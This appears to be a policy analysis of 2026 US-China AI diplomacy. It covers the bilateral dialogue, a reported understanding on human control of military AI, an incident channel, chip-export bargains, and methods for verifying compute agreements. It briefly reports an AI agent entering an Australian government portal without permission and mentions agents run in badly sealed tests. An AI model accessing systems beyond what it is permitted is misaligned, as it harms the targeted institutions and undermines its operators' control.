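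The first session of the AI dialogue took place during a round of trade consultations in September, according to China's Commerce Ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who set up the dialogue, also handle trade. After the May summit, researchers at Fudan University had expected this arrangement to shift the talks towards export controls.

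The extracts in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show that the US and Chinese texts that followed Xi's visit to Washington later that month are nearly identical. The White House promised another exchange "by November 2026", and China promised one "in November 2026". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the White House said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", but China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", and kept writing "AI".

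### Shenzhen and the military understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, three days after Washington restricted the rental of advanced chips to Chinese companies. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It presents this as Xi's view, not as an agreement between the two men, and does not mention chips or armies.

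The account of the military understanding comes from Bessent, who described it on American television the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of it. In the first, people must be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and in the second, "no major military operation" may begin without a person. Both navies have guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would react too slowly. Those guns would break the agreement under the first version but would probably be allowed under the second.

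It is also unclear how much a person would have to do. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, says the Chinese army wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies. He warns that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. A person would then still be involved, but only to carry out the machine's recommendation.

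The Shenzhen understanding is best treated as an American report of a conversation. VOA found no mention of it in any written statement from the meeting. About a day after the talks, the White House had not released its own account, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, and none seems to have appeared since. China has neither confirmed nor denied Bessent's version. Both governments also declined to sign a more formal declaration on military AI, which 35 countries endorsed at a summit in Spain in February 2026.

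On 20 November, Trump announced a second result, telling reporters that AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. He also repeated at the press conference that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

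The presidents should meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reports that Trump told Fox News Xi would attend. Neither government seems to have announced an AI agenda for the meeting. A text on military AI in both English and Chinese, or a first description of the guardrails, would be progress.

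### Whether the incident channel works

No public evidence shows that the incident channel was working by 4 December. Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerts, but VOA noted that he did not say whether it was operating. After the Shenzhen meeting, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* still called the channel's scope and operation unclear. It described the September agreement as one "in principle to explore" such a mechanism. It is also uncertain whether the exchange promised for November took place separately from the summit.

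For a channel to work, somebody has to decide which incidents count, which office answers the phone and how quickly a government must report. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found no answer to the first question.

An incident in June shows why such a channel might be useful. According to ChinaTechNews, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal without permission. Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect an attack. If the same agent had got into a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing might have taken it for American espionage and retaliated. American officials could prevent that with a quick call if Chinese officials believed them.

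The government receiving the call would find it hard to believe that the intrusion was an accident, because a government that had ordered it would say the same. CSIS reports that when Trump was asked in May about Chinese hacking, he said "what they do, we do too". To be convincing, the caller would probably have to hand over technical records showing what the agent did and help to shut it down. American companies might resist sharing those records, since they could reveal how the companies' models work.

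Military hotlines between the two countries have a poor record. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In September 2026, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. They held a two-day meeting on this in early November. However, The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports slow progress amid disagreements within the American administration.

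### Why rivals agree on accidents and not on speed

Both governments would suffer from a runaway AI or from terrorists who used a model to make a biological weapon, and neither would gain an advantage over the other by warning of such a danger. Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent has named uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups as possible subjects for the dialogue. The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026) reports that Foreign Minister Wang Yi also spoke of jointly preventing misuse after the Washington summit.

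The pace of development and the sale of chips are different, because they change who is ahead. A little algebra makes the difference clear. Suppose a measure prevents damage worth *D* to each country and shifts the balance of power by *x* in China's favour. If both governments value a unit of relative power at *w*, the measure is worth

*D* − *wx* to the United States and *D* + *wx* to China.

Both accept it only if *D* is larger than the size of *wx*. The table uses made-up numbers, with *w* = 1.

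| Measure | *D* | *x* | Worth to the US | Worth to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Joint pause that both keep | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Joint pause that China secretly breaks | 4 | 6 | −2 | 10 |
| Joint pause that locks in the American lead | 4 | −6 | 10 | −2 |
| American chip sales | 0 | 3 | −3 | 3 |

The incident channel prevents less damage than any other measure that prevents some, but it is the easiest to agree on because it does not change the balance between the two countries. A joint pause could be worth four times as much to both, but both will refuse it if Washington expects China to cheat and Beijing expects the pause to keep it in second place. Inspections might reassure Washington, while Beijing would need some promise about its position after the pause, such as access to the benefits of the most advanced models.

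Chip sales don't benefit both countries in this example, so China has to offer something else in exchange. It offered rare earths in 2025, which means chip access is negotiable when China has something the United States urgently needs.

### The "chips for safety" bargain

China could also promise stronger safety precautions in return for the United States relaxing its export controls, a "chips for safety" deal. Singer argues that Washington should reject any such deal, as it did in 2024. He also calls a grand bargain to end the AI competition unrealistic and undesirable. He wants the talks to cover only extreme risks, starting with how to test models for them.

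The United States has good reasons to refuse the exchange. China could abandon its precautions after the chips were delivered, and the United States could not take the chips back. China also has its own reasons to prevent an AI catastrophe. In the table, the safety measure is worth 4 to each side and the chip sale is worth −3 to the United States, so the exchange would leave the United States ahead by 1. But if China would have adopted the measure anyway, the sale would leave the United States 3 worse off and gain it no additional safety. More compute would also help Chinese developers build more capable models, which might need even better safeguards.

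The case for refusing is weaker for rented chips. An American cloud company can cut off a customer overnight, so Washington could make access depend on safety tests and end it if the tests stopped. Officials could in theory attach such conditions to the licences that the November rule requires. Neither government has publicly proposed this. Bessent, who leads the dialogue for the United States, said after Shenzhen that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

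### China's complaint about containment

Chinese officials and commentators suspect that American talk of safety is partly meant to hold China back. On 1 December the Commerce Ministry called the rules on remote access and advanced chips an attempt "to suppress China's artificial intelligence development", according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'*. Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, takes the milder view in Global Times that Washington wants to manage the risks together with China while keeping its technological advantage.

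Cui's description is accurate, and American officials would hardly dispute it. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury, which leads the AI dialogue, also helped write the rental rule. It must look to Beijing as if the same people are offering to share safety methods and cutting off the chips. On the day of the Chinese ministry's complaint, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, insisted both that the United States was not pursuing the "strangulation of China" and that the balance of power in the region must be favourable.

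The safety concerns still have a factual basis. The worst known incidents of 2026 involved American models, and American companies paused their own work in response. Xi attended the Shenzhen meeting despite the complaint. But the complaint suggests that Beijing will be suspicious of proposals that require it to disclose where its chips are, since Washington could use that information to enforce its export controls.

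### What inspectors could check

Large data centres are the easiest thing to verify, because satellites can see the buildings, the cooling equipment and the power lines. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips needs about 150 megawatts, at 1.5 kilowatts a chip including cooling. Small clusters are harder to detect. The November rule's threshold is about 330 of Nvidia's B200 chips, which need about 0.7 megawatts, less than many ordinary factories use. An agreement that covered only the largest training runs would therefore be much easier to check than the American chip rules.

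Inspectors could also count chips, because a few factories make nearly all the advanced ones, and they could check a random sample instead of visiting every machine. If 5 percent of a country's registered chips were missing, a random check of *n* chips would find at least one missing with probability 1 − 0.95^*n*, so checking 59 would give a 95 percent chance. If only 1 percent were missing, inspectors would need to check about 300 for the same chance. Sampling registered chips would not detect chips that were never registered, such as smuggled ones.

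An inspector who knows where the chips are must still find out what they are being used for. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a copy of the model they are training, and that the developer be required to show inspectors a training record that reproduces those copies. A developer that had secretly trained a larger model could not easily produce a matching record.

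A later study, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent methods for checking how thousands of advanced chips are used. They include security features inside the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes for whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues think governments could eventually combine these methods to verify an agreement, but many of the devices don't exist yet or haven't been tested against serious attempts to defeat them. Trust would also be a problem, because Chinese regulators were already suspicious of the H20 and would surely object to an American chip with a built-in monitor.

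The two countries could start cooperating on testing sooner. In his November speech, Bessent said he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Singer thinks they could compare how they organise red teams, groups of testers who try to make a model misbehave. He opposes sharing specialised biological knowledge that could make a model more dangerous, or prompts that extract sensitive data.

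Each country could also test the other's models. American and British testers already do this with Chinese open-weight models, which they can download without permission. China would have more trouble, because the best American models are closed and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer them there. Even with good access, testers would miss the models that a company uses only internally, and AI may be speeding up research the most through that internal use.

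### What they could not check

A better training method can fit in a few pages of code or in one researcher's head, and satellites cannot detect it. Copies of a finished model are nearly as easy to hide. Kimi K3, for example, would fit on one portable hard drive. A government could destroy a model in front of inspectors and secretly keep a copy. Limits on training are therefore more practical than a ban on owning existing models.

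Military use may be the hardest to verify. A drone that waits for an officer's approval looks the same from outside as one that doesn't, and a software update can turn one into the other. Inspectors would need access to command systems that both armies keep secret. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the Shenzhen understanding.

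An unverifiable promise can still have some value when both sides have their own reasons to keep it, as with nuclear weapons. They are less likely to have such reasons with ordinary weapons in a war. If jamming cut the link between a drone and its operator, an army that let the drone choose its own targets would have an immediate advantage, and its enemy would have little reason not to do the same.

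### China's rules at home

China regulates its AI companies more strictly than the United States does, though mostly for reasons unrelated to runaway AI. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion have had to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms with the internet regulator. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks, beginning with content that offends "core socialist values". It requires a model to refuse at least 95 percent of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images and video.

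These rules let officials keep a product off the market, which the voluntary White House accord does not. But they exempt research and internal use that the public never sees, so they would not have stopped a Chinese laboratory from running agents in a badly sealed test or using an untested model to build the next one.

Chinese work on extreme risks is growing, though most of it is voluntary. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments that cover red-team testing. Government standards experts published a second version of their AI safety framework in September 2025, which discusses the loss of human control. Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institute, has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Singer reports that Jack Clark of Anthropic found the results similar to his company's.

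None of the models that American and British testers examined had safeguards that would stop a determined attacker. The Chinese government has shown that it can make companies control what their models say about politics, but it has not yet required the same care with hacking or biology, at least for the models its companies release to the world.

### China's proposals abroad

China wants the United Nations to lead international AI governance. Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China offered to host in Shanghai. When foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun was asked in September 2026 whether the dialogue with Washington would be enough to govern AI, he replied that China wants the UN to be the "main channel", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S.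 through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

China has acted on part of this programme. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries develop AI, and in July 2026 China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). These countries get technology and some say in the rules, and Chinese companies may get customers. Trump takes the opposite view of global institutions. He said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reports.

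The Chinese proposals would require little of China's own laboratories. They include common safety standards and wider access to technology, but no limit on the most powerful models and no foreign inspections of Chinese data centres. The United States has offered China neither a limit nor inspections. Beijing could start to show that it takes the danger seriously, without American consent, by requiring Chinese companies to test their most capable models for hacking and biological risks before they publish the weights.
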